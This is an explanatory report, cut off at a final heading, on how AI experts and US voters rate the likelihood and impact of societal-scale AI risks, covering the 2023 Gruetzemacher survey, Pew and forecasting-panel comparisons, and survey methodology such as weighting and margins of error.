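# How AI experts and US voters see the societal-scale risks of AI, and what the difference means for governance

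## What is compared: the risks, the experts and the voters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as writing, programming or deciding who gets a loan. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much damage such systems could do to whole societies. In surveys, Americans outside the field tend to rate the large risks of AI as both more likely and more harmful than AI researchers do, although the two groups rank the risks in a broadly similar order. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern from an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters. Several terms in that finding have more than one meaning, so this section defines them first.

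### Societal-scale risk

A societal-scale risk is a possible harm from AI to a nation, a large social group or a large system such as finance or elections, up to and including human extinction. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, but also counts harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. Neither definition gives a number for how widespread the harm must be. If one bank's faulty software wrongly refuses one applicant a mortgage, the harm is individual, but it becomes societal if most of a country's banks use the same software and it turns down applicants from one ethnic group.

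Two related terms cause confusion. "Systemic risk", in the European Union's AI Act, covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task). *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adopts that legal definition. A specialised trading program that crashed a stock market would be a societal-scale risk but not a systemic risk under this definition. "Existential risk" is less clearly defined. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that writers on both sides of the debate used "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential" for human extinction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it to cover rule by AI and the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so their figures for existential risk are not directly comparable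 with those from a survey that asked only about extinction.

They divided societal-scale risk into 18 scenarios in seven classes:

| Class | Scenarios | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 3 | Automated trading systems with too little oversight set off a stock market crash |
| Ethical | 3 | Biased software worsens discrimination in hiring, lending or criminal sentencing |
| Misuse | 3 | Terrorists use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon and attack civilians with it |
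| Accident | 2 | A disaster warning system malfunctions and many people die |
| Geopolitical | 3 | An AI arms race between the United States and China leads to direct military conflict |
| Environmental | 1 | Computing for AI uses so much energy that the emissions further destabilise the climate |
| Existential | 3 | People lose control of an automated food supply, and famine brings down governments |

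All the questions concerned "advanced" AI, much more capable than the systems of 2023, and a period of "the next decade or two".

Sorting the risks into classes involves some judgement. A society that can no longer tell what is true because people trust AI too much appears under accidents, while deliberate disinformation by an adversary appears under geopolitics. The environmental class consists of a single question. Critch and Russell instead classified harms by who is accountable for them. At one end they put harms for which nobody in particular is responsible, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and the US stock market lost over a trillion dollars in minutes. At the other end they put weapons that states build on purpose. Respondents can rate only the risks on the list they are given, so a finding that two groups order the risks alike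 applies only to that list.

### Likelihood and impact, level and ranking

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked respondents to rate the likelihood and impact of each scenario. Likelihood is how probable a respondent thinks the harm is within the stated period, rated on a slider from 0% to 100%. Impact is how bad they think the harm would be if it happened, rated on a slider from negligible through minor, moderate and major to catastrophic. A single question such as "how worried are you about AI?" combines the two. Someone who thinks a harm is nearly certain but mild could give the same answer as someone who thinks it is very unlikely but catastrophic, though they might want quite different things from a government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree about likelihood need to examine what could cause the harm, while those who disagree about impact need to examine what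 would follow from it.

Groups can also disagree in level or in ranking. Suppose two invented groups give these likelihoods for three risks:

| Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 50% | 70% |
| Major cyber attack | 35% | 55% |
| Human extinction | 5% | 15% |

Group B gives the higher figure for every risk, so the groups differ in level. They don't differ in ranking, because both put privacy first and extinction last. If Group B had put cyber attacks at 75%, the rankings would have differed too.

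A shared ranking gives a legislature some help in deciding what to tackle first, but it does not show how much effort the risks deserve overall. A difference in level may partly reflect habit, since some people push every slider further than others do. A similar ranking is easy to get when the list mixes very different risks. For example, most people, whatever they know about AI, will think a loss of privacy more likely than the end of humanity.

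### Adults, voters and experts

Polls on AI in the United States sample different populations that are easy to confuse. US adults are everyone aged 18 or over living in the country. Registered voters are the citizens on the electoral roll, though pollsters often take people's word that they are registered, as Gallup does in *What is the difference between registered voters and likely voters?* According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 174 million people were registered in November 2024, or 73.6% of citizens of voting age. The share of all adults is lower, because many adults are not citizens. It was roughly six in ten in 2017, according to Pew Research Center's *A basic question when reading a poll*, so a poll of registered voters leaves out nearly 40% of adults.

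Voters are older and whiter than the general public, and only 6% of them lean towards neither major party, compared with 24% of nonvoters. A February 2017 Pew Research Center poll put Donald Trump's approval at 39% among all adults and 42% among registered voters. If answers about AI differ by a similar amount, surveying voters instead of all adults could affect close results but would explain little of a wide gap between the public and experts.

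Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose voters rather than all adults because voters decide whether US policymakers keep their jobs. They also argue that voters' opinions may limit how far a democracy can respond to rapid technological change. Leaving out nonvoters is useful for a campaign, but it is a drawback for anyone asking who would bear the harm, since nonvoters also pay taxes, run businesses and use the courts.

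There is no official list of AI experts, so each research team sets its own rule for who counts, usually that the person has published or spoken at an AI conference.

### Reading a survey

Pollsters can't question 174 million people, so they question a sample, a group that stands in for the population. They pick a random sample from a list that covers nearly everyone, whereas people volunteer for an opt-in sample, often for a reward. Opt-in surveys may have errors twice as large on average as random-sample surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024).

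Samples rarely match the population, because some people are more willing to take surveys than others. College graduates, for instance, take part more often than people without a degree. Weighting corrects for this by counting some respondents more than others. Suppose graduates are half of a sample but 35% of the population. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3, which makes the proportions match the population's. Pollsters do this for many characteristics at once; Pew Research Center typically uses 12.

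The margin of error describes how far a survey result may differ from the true figure by chance. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 in 100 such samples will give a result within that distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, when it is 3 percentage points for 1,000 people, 5 points for 400 and 9 points for 120. Halving it takes four times as many people. For the 5,410 US adults in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the formula gives 1.3 points, but Pew reports 1.6 because it allows for weighting, which widens the margin.

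Besides chance in who gets sampled, a poll can be wrong because the list it draws from misses people, some people on the list refuse to answer, or others misread the question. Studies of past polls have found that the average total error is about twice what the usual margin of error implies.

Pew Research Center invited 5,961 adults from a standing panel and 5,410 answered, a response rate of 91%. The rate falls to 3% when it also accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. A low rate biases the results only to the extent that people who answer differ from those who do not. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not easily for differences in how much people care about AI, because no census records that. Weighting is harder for experts because there are no reliable population figures for them. Pew left the answers of its 1,013 AI experts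 unweighted and presented them as the views of only those who responded.

### How the question arose

People have worried about powerful AI for nearly as long as the field has existed, but for decades most of them were specialists. That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could try. Earlier surveys had covered either experts or the public. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, nobody had yet compared the two groups' views on both the likelihood and the impact of the full range of harms.

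Meanwhile the experts had begun to address the public directly. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement, which its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives in full. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s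 dangers*, that the statement was short because a longer text can bury its message and people object to small details. The statement proposed no policy. The press release added that the harms people already suffer from AI also need attention.

The two texts set off a dispute over which harms deserve attention. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the March letter within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power, and that the companies building AI should answer for these harms now. In June, a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, added that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation, and lets executives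 dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They gave the example of hospitals, which test many healthy people with mild chest pain so as not to send home the few with failing hearts. They added that leading AI scientists had raised the alarm, and that the journal had assembled no comparable expertise to dismiss it. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future ones, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

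Researchers have since tested part of the claim that distant risks crowd out present ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce that worry. This is evidence against distraction among individual readers, but it leaves open whether funders and regulators have limited attention, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as unsettled. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction drove investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the institute behind the March letter.

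Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety, which focuses more on loss of control and extinction, or AI ethics, which focuses more on bias and other present harms. However, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can itself worsen existential risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also did not separate near risks from distant ones. They asked respondents to rate bias, cyber attacks and extinction individually, over the same time horizon and with the same two sliders.

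## The October 2023 survey of experts and voters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave experts and voters the same descriptions of the 18 risks, so differences in wording cannot explain a gap between the groups. They posted the results on 10 June 2024 as a preprint, a paper released before journal review. In January 2026 the preprint's listing still had only the first version and no journal reference.

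### The questionnaire

Respondents saw the 18 scenarios in random order and rated each on two sliders, giving 36 ratings per person. They also answered two policy questions, on who should oversee AI and how fast its development should go. People tire towards the end of a long list, and they judge each new harm partly against the ones they have just read about, so a stock market crash may look mild straight after human extinction. Random order spreads these effects across all the scenarios, though it does not remove them.

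The likelihood slider started at 0% and the impact slider at "negligible", so an untouched slider looks the same as a deliberate choice of that answer. A starting position can also pull answers towards itself, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring would not change the gap between experts and voters if it lowered both groups' ratings equally, but it would explain some of the gap if experts were in more of a hurry and moved the sliders less far.

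Thephrase "the next decade or two" is ambiguous enough to affect the answers. If someone thinks a disaster has a 20% chance of happening in any ten years, they should put its chance over twenty years at 36%, because the chance of escaping it twice is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Two people with the same belief could therefore give answers 16 percentage points apart, depending on whether they had one decade or two in mind. The word "advanced" is also ambiguous. A respondent who doubts that much more capable systems will arrive in time might lower every likelihood, or might assume they will arrive and rate only what would follow.

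The examples in the scenarios can also steer answers. The scenario on the collapse of civilisation starts with the automated food supply. Some respondents will have rated the chance of that particular chain of events, which must be lower than the chance of collapse by any route. Others may have given a higher rating than they would have given the bare phrase, because the story made collapse easier to imagine. Institutions already used software in 2023 for the decisions described in the scenario on bias, so a respondent who thought the harm was under way could reasonably answer close to 100%. Ratings for information warfare also depend on what respondents think of rival governments, and an American voter and a researcher in another country may picture different adversaries.

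All 18 scenarios in the October 2023 survey were specific, and a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults suggests that this can make a real difference to people's answers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the 2018 respondents' average answers for 15 global risks, including 45% for the likelihood of "harmful consequences of AI". *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of polling, reports that the same respondents also judged specific problems, including surveillance, data privacy and cyber attacks, and thought each was more than 50% likely to affect a large number of Americans within ten years. Taken literally, the two sets of answers conflict, since harm from AI in general cannot be less likely than one particular harm from AI. People may have taken the general question to mean something worse, or the specific problems may have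 been easier to picture.

### The two samples

To find experts, Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 authors of papers at three conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Of these, 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, and 118 finished. The experts in this survey are therefore conference authors, from any country, who chose to answer. Their average age was 31.9, and they included 99 men and 13 women.

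The loss of two people out of 120 can hardly have changed the results. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, explains in its *FAQ* a simple way to check for this sort of error. It assumes the worst case, in which the 5% who quit before the end were the 5% least concerned about AI, and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped a question. It then recalculates the median, the middle answer when all answers are ranked. In its own survey, the median chance of extinction stayed at 5%.

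That method does not help with people who never started the survey. The average opinion of all 8,000 authors depends almost entirely on the 98.5% who did not take part. Suppose the participants put some risk at 15% on average. The average for all authors would be 5.2% if the others averaged 5%, and 29.8% if they averaged 30%.

It is also unclear which way the error runs. A survey about the dangers of AI may attract authors who worry about them. If so, the typical author is less worried than the 118 who replied, and the real gap between authors and voters is wider than the measured gap. But authors who were tired of hearing about extinction also had a reason to reply, which would bias the results in the other direction.

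Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited 400 voters from an online panel, kept 396 and weighted the sample. This is better than common practice. Dreksler and colleagues classified 112 studies of public opinion on AI and found that 43% used online samples without quotas or weights, 39% used online samples with them, and only 18% drew people at random.

When weighting makes some respondents count for much more than others, the result depends heavily on a few people and varies more by chance. Statisticians measure this with the design effect. The usual formula for the design effect of weighting is *n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)², where *w* is each person's weight and *n* is the number of people. It equals 1 when everybody counts the same, and only 1.09 when half the people count as 0.7 of a person and half as 1.3.

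For the voters it was 2.8, which requires very uneven weights. For example, it would be 2.8 if a fifth of the voters, about 79 people, each counted as 3.7 people and everyone else counted as a third of a person. Those 79 people would then account for nearly three quarters of the result.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. Here it is 396 / 2.8, or about 141. If half of the voters give a certain answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 141), or 8.3 percentage points. Without the design effect it would be 4.9. The poll behind AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI in the 2024 Elections* surveyed 1,017 US adults from a randomly recruited panel in the same month. Its margin of error was 4.1 points, including the design effect, which corresponds to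 an effective sample size of about 570, four times as large.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the experts unweighted, so the effective sample size is the actual number of experts, 118, and the margin of error is 9 points. The margin for a difference between the two groups is √(8.3² + 9.0²), or about 12 points. A 10-point difference between the shares of experts and voters who choose a given policy could therefore be due to chance.

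Average slider positions are more precise than that, because their margin of error depends on how widely the answers spread. If the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) were 25 points on the likelihood slider, the margin for the difference between the groups on one scenario would be about 6 points. These margins don't include error from the 7,880 authors who did not take part.

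The two samples differ in more than knowledge of AI. The experts are mostly young men from around the world, while the voter sample represents the whole US electorate, which is about half women and includes many people past retirement age. A scenario of war between the United States and China means something different to a voter in Ohio than to a doctoral student in Zurich, whatever either of them knows about machine learning. Comparing only people of the same country, age and sex would help, but the expert sample is too small for that. For the 13 women among the experts, the margin of error on a percentage would be 27 points.

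### The gap in likelihood and impact

Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed the ratings with a regression, a method that estimates how much a rating shifts with one characteristic while the others stay the same. The characteristics here were the respondent's group and the class of the risk. A coefficient, written β, gives the size of each shift:

| Shift in the rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
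| Voters, compared with experts | +0.306 | +0.649 |
| Existential risks, in both groups | −1.489 | +0.958 |

Voters thus gave higher ratings than experts on both sliders, and both groups thought existential risks less likely but more harmful.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not make the scale of the coefficients clear, so it is unclear how large these shifts are in ordinary terms. The scale cannot be probability from 0 to 1, because a coefficient of −1.489 would then lower a likelihood by 149 percentage points. If the unit were one point on the slider, voters' estimates would exceed experts' by only a third of a percentage point, which would hardly be worth reporting.

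The logit scale is more plausible, since analysts often use it for percentages to keep every prediction between 0% and 100%. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On that reading, if experts put a risk at 40%, its logit is −0.405. Adding 0.306 gives −0.099, so voters would put the same risk at 47.5%. The same coefficient produces smaller shifts near the ends of the scale, where 5% among experts would become 6.7% among voters, so no single gap in percentage points would describe every risk. The existential coefficient would produce a much larger shift, from 40% down to 13%.

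Coefficients from the same model can be compared without knowing the rating scale. For likelihood, the coefficient for existential risks is almost five times the coefficient for voters, so a risk's rating depends far more on whether the risk is existential than on whether a voter or an expert rates it. For impact, the ratio is only about 1.5. Relative to the difference between kinds of risk, voters and experts therefore disagree more about impact than about likelihood.

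Voters rated misuse, such as terrorism with AI, higher than experts did, and the gap was wider than usual for both likelihood and impact. For existential risks, the gap was wider than usual only for likelihood. The design of the impact slider may partly explain this. Its top label is "catastrophic", and most people, expert or not, will rate human extinction near the top, which leaves little room for one group to exceed the other. The likelihood slider leaves plenty of room above a low rating. Experts and voters may therefore differ more about the impact of existential risks than the slider could record.

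An uneven gap can also change the ranking, most likely by moving misuse risks up the voters' list.

### Which risks came first

Gruetzemacher and colleagues show the averages for individual scenarios only in charts. Dreksler and colleagues took the voters' values from those charts and identified the risks that voters considered most likely and most harmful. They also multiplied each risk's average likelihood by its average impact to get a rough measure of expected harm. The table lists the risks in the order Dreksler and colleagues name them.

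| Most likely (average above 50%) | Most harmful | High on likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Information warfare | Terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction | Information warfare |
| Loss of privacy | Collapse of civilisation | Cyber attacks |
| Economic instability | Terrorist use of AI weapons | Terrorist use of AI weapons |
| Deterioration of knowledge | Extinction | Deterioration of knowledge |
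| Monopolies | | Loss of privacy |
| Terrorist use of AI weapons | | Economic instability |
| Cyber attacks | | |
| Bias and discrimination | | |

The eight most likely risks include economic, ethical, geopolitical, misuse and accident scenarios, but not the environmental risk or any existential risk. Terrorist use of AI weapons is the only risk that voters considered among both the most likely and the most harmful, which is consistent with the additional gap on misuse in the regression.

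The charts need careful reading because the text and the captions disagree about which panel is which in two of the figures. The voters' lists, however, agree with the regression. Existential risks are absent from the first column, which ranks likelihood, but make up half of the second, which ranks impact, as we would expect if both groups thought them less likely and more harmful. If the two sets of ratings had been swapped, the pattern would be reversed.

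The result of multiplying the two ratings depends on how much worse each label on the impact slider is taken to be than the one before. Suppose one harm is 60% likely and "moderate", while another is 20% likely and "catastrophic". If the five labels count as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the moderate harm scores 1.2 and the catastrophic one 0.8. If each label instead means ten times as much harm as the one before, starting from 1 for "negligible", the moderate harm scores 60 and the catastrophic one 2,000. The first scale makes a catastrophic harm only twice as bad as a moderate one, which few people would say of the end of humanity. Extinction and collapse are therefore missing from the third column partly because of how the labels are scored, and their absence doesn't show that voters want governments to deal with privacy first.

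Rating likelihood and harm separately reveals differences that a single question about concern would hide. In 2023 the polling company YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked about a thousand registered voters how concerned they were about various risks. Dreksler and colleagues report that similar shares were very or extremely concerned about racial or gender bias in AI (56%) and extinction (50%). On the sliders, voters rated bias as more likely than not but did not place it among the most harmful risks. They placed extinction among the most harmful but rated its likelihood below 50%.

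Since every scenario involved AI, the survey cannot show how voters would rank AI against their other worries. The 2018 survey included other risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI reports that the public rated harm from AI and synthetic biology as the least likely of 15 global risks, both at 45%, and natural disasters as the most likely, at 69%. For impact, AI scored 2.29, where 2 means moderate, and only failure to address climate change scored lower. Weapons of mass destruction scored highest for impact, at 3.04, and terrorist use of such weapons also appears among the most harmful AI risks in the 2023 survey.

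Those answers predate ChatGPT, but AI still ranked low a few months after its release. In a poll from early 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues describe, Americans were more concerned about nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and a pandemic than about AI. Voters can rate the risks of AI much higher than experts do and still think other problems are more pressing.

No comparable list has been published for the experts, so the evidence that both groups rank the risks similarly is strongest for broad classes of risk. Both groups ranked existential risks low for likelihood and high for impact. It is harder to be confident that they agree on the middle of the list, because the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 points and a risk could move several places by chance.

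### Risks that people rated alike

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also calculated correlations between the ratings of different scenarios and looked for clusters, which are sets of scenarios whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings of two scenarios rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that one rating does not help predict the other. Some clusters appeared among both experts and voters, and others in only one group.

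Clusters are different from rankings. If every respondent put extinction exactly 40 points below loss of privacy, the two would be far apart in the ranking but perfectly correlated. A cluster suggests that people think several risks have something in common, such as a cause or a culprit. Suppose that voters who expect cyber attacks also expect information warfare, while experts who expect one are no more likely than other experts to expect the other. Voters might be thinking of a hostile government that would do both, while experts might be thinking of two technical problems with separate solutions. The groups could then agree on how likely each risk is but disagree about whether one policy would reduce both.

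Clusters that appear in both groups are more reliable than those that appear in only one, because chance would have to produce the same pattern twice. The 18 scenarios form 153 pairs for each slider, so some pairs will look related by chance. With 118 experts, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.62, and the effective sample of 141 voters gives nearly the same range. A pair of risks with a correlation of 0.55 among voters and 0.40 among experts might therefore fall in the same cluster in one group but not the other, even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

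People's habits with the sliders can also create clusters. If some people push every slider far to the right while more cautious people rate everything low, their ratings of cyber attacks, monopolies and extinction will rise and fall together. This produces positive correlations even between unrelated risks. One remedy is to subtract each person's average rating from their answers before calculating the correlations, which leaves how high or low they rated each risk relative to that average.

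## Other surveys that questioned both groups

In several other surveys, experts and the public answered the same questions about AI. Most found the public more negative, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey did, but the gap was wide for some harms and absent for others. None repeated that survey's 18 scenarios or two sliders. They covered hopes as well as fears, and most of the harms were milder than war or extinction, so they test only part of the 2023 result.

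### Pew Research Center's comparison

Pew Research Center published the largest of these comparisons in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts from 14 August to 31 October. To find the experts, its researchers listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, on subjects that included business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. The experts had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work related to AI. They come from a wider range of professions than the machine learning authors in the 2023 survey, but they all live in one country.

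This design avoids two weaknesses of the 2023 survey. Both groups live in the same country, so experts living abroad can't explain the gap. The samples are also much larger. If the experts were a random sample, the margin of error for a difference between the groups would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 12 in 2023. But the experts were volunteers, and those who ignored Pew's email may think differently.

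The two groups gave very different answers about AI in general:

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 23% | 73% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 38% | 38% |
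| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 43% | 15% |

The same share of each group was equally excited and concerned. Among the rest, experts were more often excited than concerned, by about three to one, while the public was more often concerned than excited, by nearly five to one. Most of the experts were men, who were more optimistic than women. Still, 36% of the women experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, about twice the share of the public.

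These questions ask people to weigh benefits against harms, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about harms. An expert who expects AI to cure diseases could be optimistic overall and still think a major cyber attack likely. Pew's questions about specific concerns are therefore a closer test of the 2023 result. The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* to show the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned.

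| Concern | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| People using AI to impersonate others | Higher than among experts | About two-thirds |
| Misuse of personal data | Higher than among experts | About 60% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |

The public was more worried than the experts about human connection, by 20 points, and about jobs, by 31. The groups were equally concerned about bias, and the experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information, though by little more than chance could produce. In the 2023 survey, voters gave higher ratings on average across 18 scenarios, but that average can hide individual risks on which the groups agree.

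Inaccurate information, impersonation and data misuse were the three most common of these six concerns in both groups. Of the other three, the experts were much more concerned about bias than about human connection or jobs, while the public was about equally concerned about all three. A legislature that followed either group's list would start with much the same concerns, but it would give job loss nearly as much attention as bias only if it followed the public's.

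On jobs, too, the public does not always expect more disruption than experts do. While 64% of adults and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall over 20 years, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers, and the public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Some experts may expect certain occupations to shrink but new jobs to make up for the losses.

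The two groups probably differ over truck drivers partly because they disagree about what AI can already do. Pew asked whether AI would do various tasks better than people who do them for a living. For driving, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought it would. The public's highest figure for any task was 26%, for medical diagnosis. Both groups doubted that AI would write better songs.

Only about one in ten people in each group expected AI to have a positive effect on elections or news. Similar shares, 55% of adults and 57% of experts, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Pew's survey supports the finding that the public is generally more negative about AI than experts are. But none of the concerns Pew reported involved terrorism, war between states or human extinction, so the survey can't show whether the gap on existential risks that Gruetzemacher and colleagues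 measured would appear in a larger sample.

### The public's views since 2024

Pew has questioned the public again since then, and overall attitudes have changed little. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives recent Pew figures of 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned and 37% in between, all within two points of the 2024 figures. Roser also compared five surveys that worded their questions differently, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

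*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of these, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mixture, while 13% were unsure. The positive share was almost the same in 2024, at 17%, although that question asked about the United States rather than society. Respondents were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

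The public became more familiar with AI over the same period, but not noticeably more hopeful about it. About half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported in August that young adults' concern was still rising.

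Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought so and 2% thought it was moving too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll in the autumn, 64% thought it was moving too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Pew's latest survey covered 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), published on 9 December, reported sharp rises in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. Young adults drove both increases. The share who worried that AI was moving too fast also rose.

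The change in opinion about the environment matters for the ranking that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, in which voters did not rate the environmental scenario as more likely than not. The two results are not directly comparable, because Pew asked about any effect on the environment, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues described emissions that destabilise the climate. Still, a list of voters' priorities from October 2023 may already be partly out of date, even though their overall attitude to AI has hardly changed.

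Neither of Pew's 2026 surveys included experts, so its latest expert figures are from 2024. Comparing them with the public figures from October 2026 would mix the difference between the groups with two years of change in public opinion. If experts have also become more worried about AI's effect on the environment, for example, the comparison would show a gap that does not exist.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

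The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides more recent answers from both groups. It regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for forecasts. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

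In that wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Experts were also more optimistic than the public in Pew's survey, but by 39 points rather than 15.5. The experts' figures are almost identical in the two surveys, so nearly all of the difference comes from the public, 17% of whom were optimistic in Pew's sample.

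So many Americans probably didn't change their minds between 2024 and 2026, because Pew found the public just as negative in February 2026. More likely, the people on the panel differ from the average adult. They agreed to make repeated, detailed forecasts about AI, which may appeal more to people interested in the technology. The answer options could also matter, since a middle option draws people away from both ends of the scale. But removing a middle option would normally raise the positive share among experts too, and theirs barely differed. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its figure is the better guide to what Americans in general think.

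By contrast, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, in hours of work for a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a system would succeed at 80% of tasks that take eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

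The groups were closer on what would happen by the end of 2026. Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest tasks that a system would complete with 80% success, and the public gave 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

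The public also expects AI to have less impact than experts do. The panel used the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap widened from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

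So the public expects AI to advance more slowly and bring less change than experts do, but is also less likely to expect the change to be good. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks AI diagnoses illness badly has good reason to worry about hospitals that rely on it. Together they count against one simple explanation of the 2023 result, that voters rate the risks higher because they expect more powerful systems sooner. That explanation could still hold for existential risks, because this wave of the panel included no questions for the public about them.

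Experts and the public disagreed about how AI would affect people's problem-solving and decision-making, but agreed about its effect on relationships. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. For making difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected improvement, while 39% of the public thought people would get worse. Majorities of both groups, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public, expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

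A difference in the questions may explain why that last result seems to conflict with Pew's, where the public was much more concerned than experts about losing human connection. The panel asked whether relationships would get worse, which is close to asking about likelihood, while Pew asked about concern, which combines likelihood with impact. Experts and the public may expect the same change and disagree about how much it matters. In the 2023 survey too, the groups disagreed relatively more about impact than about likelihood.

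### Comparisons with weaker samples

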